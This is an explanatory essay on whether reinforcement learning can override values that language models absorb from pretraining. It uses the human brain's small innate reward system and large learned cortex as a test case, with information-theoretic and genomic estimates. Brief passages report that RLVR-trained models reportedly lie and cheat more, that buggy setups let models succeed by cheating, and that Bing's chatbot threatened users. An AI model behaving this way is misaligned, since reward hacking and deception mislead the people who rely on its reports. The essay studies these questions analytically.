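# Small innate reward, large learned brain: what human value formation says about reinforcement learning on pretrained models

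## The argument and the human case

People are born with a fairly small set of drives and reactions, including hunger, pain, a liking for sweetness and an interest in faces. By adulthood they care about particular friends, a football club, a religion and the good opinion of colleagues. Psychologists and neuroscientists have long asked how the drives give rise to these later concerns. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now look to the same question for evidence about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model learns first by predicting an enormous amount of human text and then by receiving rewards, and researchers disagree about how far the rewards can change what it learned from the text. The disagreement is largely about values, meaning what a person or system pursues or protects for its own sake across many situations, and not merely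 what it can describe.

### How developers train a language model

For pretraining, developers collect a large body of text, most of it by human writers, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Pretraining repeats this step over trillions of tokens and involves no reward. The resulting base model continues any text plausibly. Given "I'm cold", it may well write that the speaker is going to put on a coat. Developers usually follow this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model in the same way on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions.

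Reinforcement learning (RL) changes a system so that behaviour followed by reward becomes more likely. When RL is applied to a language model, the model writes a whole answer, and a reward function, the rule that turns situations into reward, gives that answer a score. The algorithm then makes the choices that led to high-scoring answers more likely and those that led to low-scoring answers less likely.

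Developers use two main versions of reinforcement learning (RL) on pretrained models. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to score answers as those people would. The RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* explains that this method suits goals that people can recognise but cannot easily put into a formula. In RL from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether the final number is correct or whether a piece of code passes its tests.

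In 2016 the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared machine learning to a cake, with prediction as the bulk of it, supervised learning as the icing and RL as the cherry on top. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* applies the comparison to today's language models, but adds that RL may now use too much computing power to be just the cherry.

### The argument

The cake suggests a reassuring line of thought. Set out in steps, it runs:

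1. Pretraining supplies far more information and training than reinforcement learning does.
2. The larger source determines a system's values.
3. Pretraining on human text supplies humanlike values.

So the humanlike values survive reinforcement learning.

The case for premise 1 rests on counting bits, where one bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, counted them in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A model that chooses among 100,000 tokens can gain at most about 16 bits from learning which one comes next. This figure drops to about 11 because some tokens are far more common than others, and to about 3 once the model has learned a good deal about language and can use the preceding text.

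A pass-or-fail reward carries much less information. If the model passes with probability *p*, the result carries −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits. This is 1 bit when the model passes half the time and about 0.08 bits when it passes 99 times in 100, because the result is then easy to predict. The model also receives only one result per answer, at the end. Ord puts the length of an answer at more than 10,000 tokens for the reasoning models of early 2025, and at perhaps a million for the long tasks on which companies want to train agents. RL therefore provides somewhere between a ten-thousandth and a millionth of a bit per token, compared with about 3 bits for pretraining.

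In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, considers the same premise in terms of ability. He imagines a hard task on which an untrained network would succeed about once in 10¹⁰⁰ tries. Suppose pretraining raises the chance of success to 0.1 per cent and RL then raises it to 90 per cent. If each doubling of the chance counts as one bit, pretraining contributes about 322 bits and RL about 10. Byrnes points out that those 10 bits still make the difference between a system that nearly always fails and one that nearly always succeeds.

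Premise 1 looks sound as a claim about information, but it is shakier as a claim about training effort and may become outdated. Byrnes cites a guess that RLVR takes 20 per cent of training compute and allows that the share could exceed half. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, attributes the fast growth of RL to its very low starting point and expects further growth at that pace to become impractical soon.

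Premise 3 also has some support. Microsoft's Bing chatbot of 2023, which according to Byrnes had no RL in its training, became notorious for threatening its users. He considers this a human kind of craziness, unlike the single-minded pursuit of a score that he associates with RL. But "humanlike" covers a wide range, since human text contains a great deal besides kindness. One commenter on his post mentions the notebooks of sociopaths and stories about deliberately strange aliens.

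The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which the bit counts do not support by themselves. Byrnes accepts premise 1 and thinks that models get some niceness from human text, but he rejects the conclusion because he expects RLVR to dilute that niceness, at a rate he says nobody knows. He adds that if a comparatively small amount of RLVR has already produced visible misbehaviour, larger amounts are worrying. Another commenter disputes premise 2 directly, arguing that most of what pretraining stores is facts, such as which pastry a certain bakery is known for, and that such facts hardly matter to what a system pursues. Goals and dispositions might take up very little room; the commenter notes that a whole RL training script fits in about 500 lines of Python. Byrnes replies that pretraining also supplies goal-like patterns. Once a model can operate tools, its expectation that a cold person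 puts on a coat can lead it to fetch one. This reply is fair, but it shows only that pretraining contributes to goals, and gives no reason to think that the contribution prevails when a reward conflicts with it.

### The human case as a test

The human brain also combines a large source with a small one. Much of the brain, including the cortex, learns its content within a lifetime, largely by predicting the next sensory input. A smaller set of mostly innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem supplies drives, reflexes and reward signals. If the larger source always determined values, innate rewards should make little difference to what people want. Researchers have interpreted the human evidence in two opposite ways.

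On one reading, the human case shows that a tiny innate reward system can determine what a vast learner wants. Byrnes argues for this in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) with the example of a man, Ahmed, queuing for ice cream. An onlooker can learn what Ahmed wants and what queuing leads to, but this won't make the onlooker want to queue unless they already like ice cream or care about fitting in. Likewise, a hunter may understand an animal's mind very well and still kill it. Byrnes holds that knowledge of other people, however extensive, doesn't change what a learner wants, and that those wants trace back to innate reward. He guesses that the part of the human reward function behind compassion and norm-following would take dozens to hundreds of lines of readable code, but says that nobody has yet worked out what those lines are.

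In an essay for Asterisk, neuroscience researcher Adam Marblestone compares squirrels, which learn to bury nuts, with humans, who learn social deception. The learning parts of their brains have largely the same structure, and he attributes the difference in what they learn to the innate signals that train them. The comparison is suggestive but rather loose, because squirrels and people also differ in body, brain size and upbringing.

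On the other reading, most of what people value comes from experience and culture, so the learned part has more influence than the innate reward. Much of the material for this reading comes from a 2023 interview with Quintin Pope on the podcast AXRP. Pope was then a doctoral student and a leading figure in shard theory, an approach to AI safety that starts from how people form values. He describes both brains and language models as getting most of their cognition from prediction, with a little RL to direct it. He also places some human values in the predictive part. Someone thinking about how to get their mother out of a burning building thinks first of firefighters carrying her to safety. They don't think of the building exploding and throwing her body out, although that would also remove her from it. In Pope's view, the range of plans that occur to a person already reflects values before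 the person compares any of them.

People also care about things they could only have learned about from experience. Marblestone imagines feeling ashamed of making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. No innate circuit contains the concept "scientist", so whatever the reward system contributes to the shame, what the shame is about must have come from experience.

Pope falls between the two camps. His starting assumption for any trait is that genes and environment each account for about half, and he thinks genes act mainly through the reward system. On this view, genes make sugar more rewarding for some people than for others, but people learn to want ice cream by eating it in childhood. This eases an apparent conflict, discussed in *Heritability, behaviorism, and within-lifetime RL*, between the finding that genes substantially predict personality and the theory that people learn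 their goals within a lifetime. Both can be true if what people inherit is largely a set of rewards to learn from.

The two readings partly answer different questions. One is about the direction of a person's wants (towards approval, away from pain), and the other is about their content (whose approval, and for what). To tell how much innate reactions and upbringing each matter, one has to study people with unusual innate reactions who had an ordinary upbringing, and people with ordinary reactions who grew up in very different cultures, so that only one source varies at a time.

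The test also has a built-in weakness. Pope notes that the brain's reward circuits supervise learning throughout life, whereas developers usually start RL after pretraining. A human infant has no finished set of values for reward to overturn. So the human case can show that a small reward system can shape a large learner's values as they form. It is harder to tell from the human case whether such a system could displace existing values.

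### Three senses of "small"

People on both sides call the reward "small", and they mean at least three things by it.

*Specification size* is the number of bits needed to write down the reward function, which Byrnes estimates in lines of code. *Delivered information* is the number of bits carried by the reward signals that arrive during learning, which is what Ord counted. One can be large while the other is small. The reward model in RLHF is a large network, so its specification is huge, though it may deliver only a single score for each answer. A program that checks a sum takes a few lines and can deliver rewards for as long as it runs.

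*Influence* is how different the result would have been with another reward function, or with none. Neither of the other quantities determines it. Suppose a program learns chess from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Reversing the sign changes the reward function by a single bit, and the new function takes just as long to write down. Each game still ends in one result, so the reward can carry as much information as before. The program still learns the board and the rules, but it now uses that knowledge to lose.

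It does not follow that reward always wins. When developers train a language model with RL, they sometimes add a penalty for departing from the pretrained model's behaviour. Call the strength of this penalty β. If training runs all the way to its optimum, then for any two behaviours

odds after RL = odds before RL × exp(difference in reward / β).

Suppose a pretrained model responds kindly 99 times in 100 and cruelly once, and a badly chosen reward function gives cruelty one point more. With β at 1, cruelty rises from 1 per cent to just under 3 per cent, and the pretrained habit survives. With β at 0.1, cruelty rises above 99 per cent. Reversing the sign of the reward at that setting lowers cruelty to less than one case in two million. The formula doesn't include the amount of pretraining text. Pretraining matters only through the odds it sets, and a strong enough reward can outweigh even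 very uneven odds. Premise 2 is therefore false as a general law. It might still hold for the way companies actually train their models, which is an empirical question.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, offers what he calls a speculative explanation of why the few bits RL delivers have so much effect. RL can bring strong gains in as few as ten training steps, which is practically impossible with pretraining. Further prediction training on a model's own successful answers gives a signal at every token but works less well, so the density of the signal cannot explain the gains. Millidge suggests that most of what prediction teaches is irrelevant to the task, while the few bits from a reward all concern success.

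His account also includes limits on RL that support the other side. RL can make only small changes to the pretrained model; it could not teach a language from scratch, and it can teach little if the model never succeeds to begin with. Its gains are concentrated in the rewarded tasks, and he expects little change or a slight decline elsewhere. Ord likewise suspects that RL teaches in depth but sacrifices breadth. This may be the strongest support for premise 2, because values affect behaviour across many situations and a narrow reward might leave most of them unchanged. However, Byrnes cites reports from heavy users that models trained with RLVR lie and cheat more than their predecessors. These reports are informal, and he concedes that some early training setups contained bugs that let models succeed by cheating.

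### The difference from the evolution analogy

Writers on AI safety often make another comparison with humans, the evolution analogy, which is easy to confuse with this one. In the evolution analogy, natural selection is the trainer and the target is fitness, meaning success in leaving descendants. Selection favoured fitness for a very long time, yet it produced people who use contraception. The usual conclusion is that training a system towards a target need not produce a system that pursues that target.

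Byrnes counts two steps between evolution and human behaviour. Evolution produced the innate drives over many generations, and then, within each lifetime, those drives and the environment shaped what a person wants. The human case here covers only the second step, in which the innate reward system trains one brain. Evolution's role is closer to that of the engineer who writes the reward function. Byrnes expects the programmers of future brain-like AI to write that function themselves, which leaves only one step between their work and the system's behaviour.

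Innate rewards have always differed from evolution's target, which is fitness. Marblestone explains that a reward for survival or reproduction would come far too late to teach a young animal anything, so evolution supplied intermediate rewards for food, warmth, play and company. So a couple who use contraception are a failure of training if the standard is fitness, but they are behaving much as their innate rewards trained them to, because those rewards are for sex rather than for having descendants.

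## What is innate and what is learned in the brain

If innate rewards train each person's brain, some circuits have to work before the training begins, and others have to be able to change in response to it. Byrnes separates the two in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022, revised 2026). His *steering subsystem* is mostly innate. It consists mainly of the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain that regulates hunger, temperature and hormones, and the brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord. His *learning subsystem* consists of the cortex, the striatum beneath it and the cerebellum at the back of the head. He defines the cortex broadly to include the hippocampus, which stores memories, and part of the amygdala.

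The learning subsystem is by far the larger of the two. The cortex and striatum make up about 80 per cent of the human brain's volume and the cerebellum about another 10, and Byrnes puts the whole subsystem at over 90 per cent. His figure was 96 per cent until 2024, when he stopped counting the thalamus and the pallidum. The thalamus works closely with the cortex but also does other things, and he now regards parts of the pallidum as an extension of the brainstem. Where to draw the boundary is partly a matter of judgement, but the choice hardly changes the proportions.

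### What "from scratch" means

A part of the brain learns from scratch, in Byrnes's sense, if its output helps the animal no more often than chance until that part has learned something within the animal's lifetime. A network with random weights starts out this way, and so does an empty memory stick. The hippocampus is perhaps the easiest example to accept, because an animal has nothing to recall until it has stored some memories. Byrnes proposes that the whole cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum also learn from scratch.

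Under this definition, genes can still fix the rules by which connections between neurons change, the rules by which a region turns inputs into outputs, the large-scale wiring between regions, and settings such as how fast each region learns at each age. None of this has to be simple. Byrnes would still say the cortex learns from scratch if 50,000 patches of it had 50,000 different learning rules, although he doesn't think they do. The definition excludes only innate content, meaning connections that already store something useful, such as what a snake looks like. Similarly, engineers often design image-recognition networks to detect patterns among neighbouring pixels anywhere in a picture. This makes some things much easier to learn than others, but a network with random weights still can't recognise anything.

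Learning from scratch is therefore compatible with a good deal of innate behaviour. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can tell a good song from a bad one but contains no instructions for singing. The bird tries out sounds, and its learning circuits keep the ones the brainstem rates highly. Every member of the species might learn much the same song this way, and most people would call it innate. A fetus can also learn from sounds and from its own movements, so behaviour present at birth may already be learned.

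The steering subsystem also changes with experience, but in a more limited way. A circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive after it has won a series of fights, and a circuit in rats raises the appetite for salt after repeated shortages. Byrnes compares such circuits to a counter in a computer program, because they adjust one or a few quantities that serve a fixed purpose, whereas a learning region may adjust millions. He accepts that borderline cases could exist but says the cases he has met clearly belong to one type or the other.

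### Why each subsystem needs its own senses

A dark shape that expands in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a bird coming down on it. The mouse runs, and it can't safely learn to do this by trial and error. According to Byrnes, a detector in the brainstem connects directly to a circuit for running away.

The mouse also has a visual cortex, which is much better at telling things apart. But if the visual cortex learns from scratch, it finds its own patterns in the input from the eyes. Some of its neurons may come to represent expanding dark shapes, but perhaps none will, and which ones do will differ from mouse to mouse. Genes can't connect the escape circuit to neurons whose role isn't fixed in advance, so an innate reaction needs an innate detector. For vision this is the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that, as the Asterisk essay explains, picks out motion, faces and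 threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene. Taste similarly has one centre in the cortex and another in the brainstem.

The same restriction applies to reward. Innate circuits can reward a sweet taste because the brainstem itself detects sweetness, but they need some other connection to a learned concept such as Marblestone's "scientist". Byrnes proposes that a set of learned circuits, the thought assessors, provides this connection by predicting innate reactions from what a person is thinking.

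The steering subsystem also sends signals other than reward. Some correct particular circuits when their output is wrong, and others change how fast a region learns. Innate circuits can also influence learning by directing attention. The Asterisk essay gives the example of human infants, whose steering subsystem turns them towards faces and voices. The cortex then gets a lot of practice with faces, even if it started with no information about what a face looks like. This makes it harder to attribute a person's values to either reward or experience, since the innate system helps select the experience.

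### The evidence for the division

If the cortex is useless at birth, the brainstem and hypothalamus must produce everything useful that a newborn does. As support, Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argue that the cortex has no control over eye, face, head and limb movements at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. They also say that researchers who study early childhood repeatedly credit the cortex with things that the brainstem does.

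Another argument is that the local structure of the cortex varies rather little, even between areas that deal with vision, speech and planning. Areas with six layers of cells also change gradually into areas with three. Byrnes infers that roughly the same learning procedure runs everywhere, and that areas do different things because they receive different inputs and training signals. A commenter on his post objects that areas also differ in how they develop. Byrnes accepts that they differ but regards the differences as different settings of one procedure.

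Byrnes's third argument concerns the cerebellum's roughly 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that combine incoming signals in many ways. He thinks granule cells connect to nearby inputs at random. The genome could hardly specify so many connections, and genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of a comparable structure. If the connections are random, the neurons that receive the combined signals must learn how to interpret them. The argument is stronger for the cerebellum than for the cortex. As the commenter points out, neighbouring input cells in the cortex tend to respond to similar things, so genes could prepare the next layer for them even if the exact connections were random.

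Byrnes's main reason for believing that these regions learn from scratch is that he has assumed it for years, and the assumption keeps leading him to good explanations of facts in neuroscience and psychology. That is a fair reason to keep a working hypothesis, but it is hard for anyone else to check.

### What the cell atlases add

In 2023 several teams published atlases of the cell types in the mouse brain. They measured which genes were active in each of millions of cells, then used software to group cells with similar activity into clusters, which serve as cell types. In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) sorted about 4 million cells into 5,322 clusters, and 98 per cent of the clusters were neuronal. The hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain had the most clusters. The cortex, broadly defined, has 4 to 15 times the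 volume of any other major structure, but its excitatory neurons formed only 517 clusters, compared with 1,431 for the excitatory, serotonin and dopamine neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain.

*The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023) used a different clustering method to sort about 4.4 million cell nuclei into 4,998 clusters. Diversity was greatest in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus, then the pons and medulla, the lower parts of the brainstem. A third atlas, *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain* (2023), mapped more than 5,000 neuronal clusters in images of about 10 million cells. It has the same 338 broader groups as the atlas by Yao and colleagues, so it adds more about where cells are than about how many types exist.

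Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, explain this pattern with Byrnes's two subsystems. They propose that the number of cell types *T* follows a power law in the number of neurons *N*:

*T* = *c* × *N*^α

Here *c* is a constant, and α is below 1 in the learning subsystem (sublinear scaling) and above 1 in the steering subsystem (superlinear scaling). For example, with a made-up α of 0.1, a region with a thousand times as many neurons has only twice as many types. With a made-up α of 1.2, a region with ten times as many neurons has about sixteen times as many types. The superlinear pattern must break down at some point, since a region can't have more types than neurons.

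Chen and Macosko interpret the learning subsystem as growing by repeating the same few units, much as developers enlarge a neural network by adding more weights. They note that the human cortex grew to twice the size of the chimpanzee's within about 6 million years, and they attribute this to extra copies of existing cell types. The steering subsystem instead needs a special circuit for each problem. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order while the animal isn't breathing in. They compare such circuits to the part of a tax program that lists every rule and exception.

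Chen and Macosko then infer that the steering subsystem works as a "high-dimensional" reward function, one in which reward depends on many separate variables. A chess program can learn from a single condition, checkmate, but an animal can fail in many ways. They list innate aversions to pain, thirst, itch, nausea, bitter tastes, loneliness and embarrassment, along with a similar range of pleasures. They also cite rodent experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells produced thirst, itch or nausea, and human cases in which stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus brought on despair, shame or extreme generosity. If they are right, the innate reward system is small in volume but complex, and its specification size could be large.

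The stimulation experiments are better evidence for this than the cell counts, because they link particular cells to particular motives. The counts include cell types that don't produce reward, such as those in a circuit for swallowing, and nobody knows what share of the types in the hypothalamus and brainstem is involved in reward. The atlases also describe mice, so we can't use them to tell how much circuitry lies behind specifically human social feelings.

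Yao and colleagues also report two findings that weaken this contrast. Clusters in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain are more alike than those in the cortex, and a single area of cortex contains more clusters than many of the small nuclei in the other three regions. Much of the diversity in those three regions comes from their many small, varied subregions. Chen and Macosko also count the thalamus among the most diverse regions, but Yao and colleagues found comparatively few clusters in it.

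The preprint by Chen and Macosko has not been peer reviewed. It also isn't independent support for Byrnes, whom they thank for inspiring the concept and helping with the writing. They also thank Marblestone, whose Asterisk essay cites the atlas by Langlieb and colleagues as support for Byrnes's theory. Chen and Macosko both worked on that atlas. The high diversity of the steering regions is well established, since two teams found it with different methods. The inference from that diversity to a complex reward function is a reasonable guess by people who already favoured the theory.

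### The case for innate content in the cortex

Many psychologists think that infants start with more than a learning procedure. Elizabeth Spelke argues that they are born with a few systems for representing objects, agents, number and space, which she calls core knowledge. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker argue for a larger set of specialised mental modules, and Byrnes expects them to reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Other researchers speak of "evolutionary pretraining", meaning that the cortex starts out like a network that evolution has already trained. If they are right, a newborn's brain resembles a pretrained language model much more closely than Byrnes allows.

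Experiments with newborns support this view. Newborns follow a face-like pattern with their eyes more than a scrambled one. Véronique Izard and colleagues reported in 2009 that newborns who had heard sequences of a fixed number of syllables looked longer at pictures with the same number of objects.

For any such finding, Byrnes would ask whether it is reliable, whether the infant could have learned the behaviour, and which part of the brain produces it. He gives the claim that newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues as an example of unreliable evidence. Infants also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music, though two well-known books present the imitation as fact. Even a three-month-old could have learned a behaviour, having already been awake for about 4 million seconds.

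The preference for faces passes the first two tests fairly well, but John Morton and Mark Johnson argued in 1991 that it comes from below the cortex, which is what Byrnes's theory requires. The number result fits his theory less well, because a newborn has had little time to learn such a match and it is harder to believe that the brainstem could compare a number of sounds to a number of objects. But the experiment measured where infants looked, so it can't show which part of the brain made the comparison.

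Adults have patches of visual cortex that respond mainly to faces, in much the same place from person to person. Michael Arcaro and colleagues found in 2017 that monkeys raised without seeing faces didn't develop these patches, which suggests that the patches depend on experience. But N. Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues found in 2020 that people blind from birth have face responses in a similar place when they touch 3D-printed faces. The two results are compatible if innate wiring makes one location suitable for faces and experience supplies the content, which Byrnes's definition permits.

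The sharpest disagreement under Byrnes's post is about whether the brain's edge detectors are innate. One commenter points out that neurons in an animal's visual cortex still respond to edges at particular angles when its eyelids are kept shut from the start. The commenter argues that evolution had good reason to build in these detectors, since edges have existed for as long as eyes have. Byrnes asks whether this still happens without retinal waves, bursts of activity that sweep across the retina before the eyes open and could serve as practice data. The commenter replies that blocking the waves disrupts the cortex about as badly as being born without eyes. This favours Byrnes, since it suggests that the cortex needs input to develop properly, even if the eye generates that input in the dark.

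But the commenter also shows a weakness in the definition by imagining a learning rule whose first step sets every connection to its adult value. A cortex with this rule would meet the definition of learning from scratch, even though its content would effectively be innate. Byrnes's claim is therefore substantive only if the innate rules are fairly general. The commenter eventually accepts that a program could learn from scratch and work much like a brain, but still doubts that real brains develop that way.

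This dispute matters less for the origin of values than its intensity suggests. An infant that can track objects or compare numbers has some knowledge, but we can't infer from this what it wants. The innate location of the face area matters more. If faces are reliably represented in the same patch of cortex, genes could connect a reward circuit to that patch, which would give innate drives direct access to at least one learned concept.

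Two kinds of finding would count strongly against learning from scratch. One is a useful behaviour that appears before any relevant experience, including experience in the womb and practice data such as retinal waves, and that disappears when experimenters silence the cortex. The other is a set of cortical neurons that represent the same specific thing in every individual, even when experimenters have blocked the activity those neurons could have learned it from. Byrnes expects minor exceptions, so a few isolated cases wouldn't refute the theory, but cases across many areas of the cortex would.

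## How much of a reward function the genome can specify

The genome limits how complex the innate circuits of the hypothalamus and brainstem can be. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases, so each position can hold at most 2 bits (log₂ 4). The human genome has about 3.1 billion positions, so it can hold at most about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. *Lost in translation*, a paper on how much brain architecture people can share, compares this to an old compact disc. Everyone carries two copies of the genome, but they are so similar that the second adds little information.

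People also quote a figure of 3 gigabytes, which confuses bases with bytes. Dwarkesh Patel gives it in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, his December 2025 podcast interview with Marblestone. A text file with one letter per base would take up about 3 gigabytes, but it would use 8 bits for each base although 2 bits are enough.

Much of this DNA probably has no function. Natural selection tends to remove mutations that damage something an animal needs, so the stretches of DNA that matter change less than the rest. Geneticists call these stretches constrained. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, compared pairs of mammal genomes, such as human and horse, and measured the distances between places where one of the two had gained or lost DNA. Long distances without such changes were more common than chance would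 produce, and from this excess they estimated that selection currently protects 8.2 per cent of the human genome (range 7.1 to 9.2 per cent). At 2 bits a base, that is about 64 megabytes (range 55 to 72).

Estimates of how much of the genome is functional depend on the method. The ENCODE project tested DNA for biochemical activity and found it in about 80 per cent of the genome, but a protein can attach to a piece of DNA without doing anything useful there. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, discusses a newer comparison of 240 mammal species by Christmas and colleagues, who estimated that at least 332 million bases, or 83 megabytes, are constrained. They could pinpoint only about a third of these to the exact base. The figures in megabytes are also too high because they count 2 bits for every base, and some bases in a constrained stretch carry less because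 they can change without harm.

The 64 megabytes have to cover the whole body. As Marblestone reminds Patel, people share many genes with yeast, and much of the genome serves to keep cells alive. Only part of that information is available for the brain, and only part of the brain's share is available for reward.

### The genomic bottleneck

A complete wiring diagram of the brain would need far more space than the genome has. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, counts about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 1,000 connections (synapses) each, or about 10¹⁴ synapses in total. Specifying which neuron a synapse leads to takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so the full list takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the whole genome and about 7 million times the 64 megabytes, and it doesn't include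 the strength of each connection.

The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to specify which of its neurons connect. The worm has 302 neurons, and a table of every possible connection between them takes about 90,000 bits, while the genome can hold about 200 million. Worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring.

In larger animals, the genome has to encode rules for wiring a brain, which take up much less space than the wiring itself. Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" could wire a grid of any size, though the grid wouldn't do anything interesting. His more relevant example is an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. This very short instruction has a very complicated result, and it amounts to a reward function combined with a learning procedure.

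Zador thinks that what passes through the bottleneck is mostly wiring for innate behaviour. For example, foals walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. But the arithmetic is equally consistent with Byrnes's view that the innate part consists mainly of rewards and learning rules, because it only limits how much can be innate.

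He also suggests that the bottleneck is an advantage, because rules general enough to fit through it are likely to work in new situations. He cites the marbled lungfish, whose genome is more than 40 times the size of ours, as a sign that the human genome could have been larger. This is weak evidence, since the total size of a genome is a poor measure of how much of it is functional.

### Compressing a trained network

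*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a small "genome" can specify an artificial network that works before it has learned anything. A large network performs a task, and a much smaller network serves as its genome. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair sets all the connections in the large network.

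To find a good genome, the researchers briefly trained the large network on the task, then trained the small network to reproduce the large network's connection strengths. They restarted the large network with the small network's approximation of those strengths and repeated the cycle, 500 times in the simplest case.

In that case the task was to recognise handwritten digits, where guessing is right 10 per cent of the time. The large network had 636,010 adjustable numbers and reached about 98 per cent with ordinary training. A genome of 1,973 numbers, 322 times smaller, produced a network that scored 94 per cent before any learning. A genome of 613 numbers, 1,038 times smaller, produced one that scored 79 per cent. On colour photographs of ten kinds of object, a genome 92 times smaller than the network gave 76 per cent before learning, compared with 89 per cent for a fully trained network.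 In the video game BeamRider, performance before learning stayed excellent with genomes up to about 3,500 times smaller. For a simulated animal that had to run, the researchers report near-trained performance with a genome only 4.9 times smaller.

A useful detector can therefore have a very short description. The 613 numbers in the cruder digit reader take up about 2.5 kilobytes at 32 bits each. Innate detectors for faces or approaching shapes might have similarly short descriptions.

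The running task also gives some support to Zador's idea about general rules. Without compression, the simulated animal often learned odd ways of moving, such as tumbling or gliding along on its back. The compressed networks ran normally and adapted much faster than uncompressed ones when the researchers increased gravity by half. The image tasks gave the idea less support. A network compressed on digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a new network did. On the photographs, the compressed network started out better but didn't learn any faster.

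The experiment's compression factors fall far short of the 600,000 or more that an entirely innate human brain would need, although Shuvaev and colleagues argue that larger networks could be easier to compress. This shortfall matters less if the cortex learns from scratch, because the genome then doesn't have to specify most of its connections. Artificial networks are also highly redundant, and standard methods can remove 90 per cent of their connections with little loss. The procedure also copies what the large network has learned back into its genome. Animals don't pass on learning this way, and the researchers accept that this part is biologically unrealistic.

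### Evolved starting points

A genome might also give a brain a starting point from which it learns quickly, even if the brain can do very little at first. Midler and Vazquez (2026) simulated this in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*. In every generation, each network practised a task, and the networks that did best after practice became parents. Their offspring inherited the connection strengths the parents had before practice, with small random changes.

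The first task was to balance a pole on a moving platform for up to 1,000 time steps. After 2,000 generations, the evolved networks balanced it for about 5 steps, no better than untrained ones, although their choices of movement overlapped with those of successful networks more than chance would predict. The second task was to learn which attributes belong to which plants and animals. A network with no evolutionary history needed 1,597 rounds of training to reach a set standard, while one evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148.

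Shuvaev and colleagues found nearly the reverse, since their networks started well but learned no faster. However, Midler and Vazquez used tiny tasks, and the journal eLife judged their evidence incomplete and the difference from earlier models unclear. Their networks also inherited every connection strength in full. Their work therefore shows that evolution can produce a fast learner, but not that the instructions for building one would fit through a genomic bottleneck.

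### A thousand lines of code

Patel proposes that rewards are a good use of the genome's limited space. If evolution made animals better learners mainly by improving their reward functions, he argues, it makes sense that so little DNA can build an intelligent brain. A reward can be a single line of Python, and a thousand such lines take up little room.

Marblestone agrees and adds that the innate code doesn't have to specify in advance everything that will matter to a person. It can contain a crude detector for small, dark things that skitter towards the body, and a thought assessor can then learn to predict the resulting flinch from the word "spider". The genome has to specify the detector, the flinch and the learning rule, but not the concept of a spider.

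At 50 characters a line and one byte a character, a thousand lines come to 50 kilobytes, or 400,000 bits, which is less than a thousandth of the 64 megabytes. The thousand lines are a guess that Patel mentions in passing and doesn't derive from measurements of DNA or neurons. When he starts to ask how many megabases (millions of bases) all this takes, Marblestone says he doesn't know. Marblestone suggests that biologists could get closer to an answer by counting the genes that distinguish the cell types of the steering subsystem and control how those cells connect, and then measuring how much of the genome these genes occupy.

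The variety of those cell types suggests a longer specification, and Chen and Macosko take it as a sign of a complex reward function. Patel asks why a reward would need its own type of cell. Marblestone replies that evolution needs a way to connect one particular neuron to another without learning. He thinks different cell types most likely carry different proteins, so that a synapse forms when two matching types touch. If so, more cell types mean more wiring rules.

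The mouse atlases contain about 5,000 cell types, which form 25 million ordered pairs, so a table with a yes or no for each pair would take about 3 megabytes. Most pairs never come into contact, so a list of actual partners would be shorter. If each type connected to 20 others (a made-up number), the list would take 5,000 × 20 × 12.3 bits, or about 150 kilobytes. Neither figure is an estimate of the reward function's size, because many cell types have nothing to do with reward and wiring rules have to cover more than which types connect. But the reward function could be many times longer than a thousand lines and still fit comfortably into the genome.

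Even the full 64 megabytes would be tiny compared with the 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits of the wiring diagram, so the reward function is small in this sense whether it takes a thousand lines or a million.

### The comparison with chimpanzees

The genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees may seem to favour a very short specification of the reward function. Marblestone tells Patel that the difference involves only a tiny number of genes, and these genes have to account for the larger human cortex as well as any changes in social instincts.

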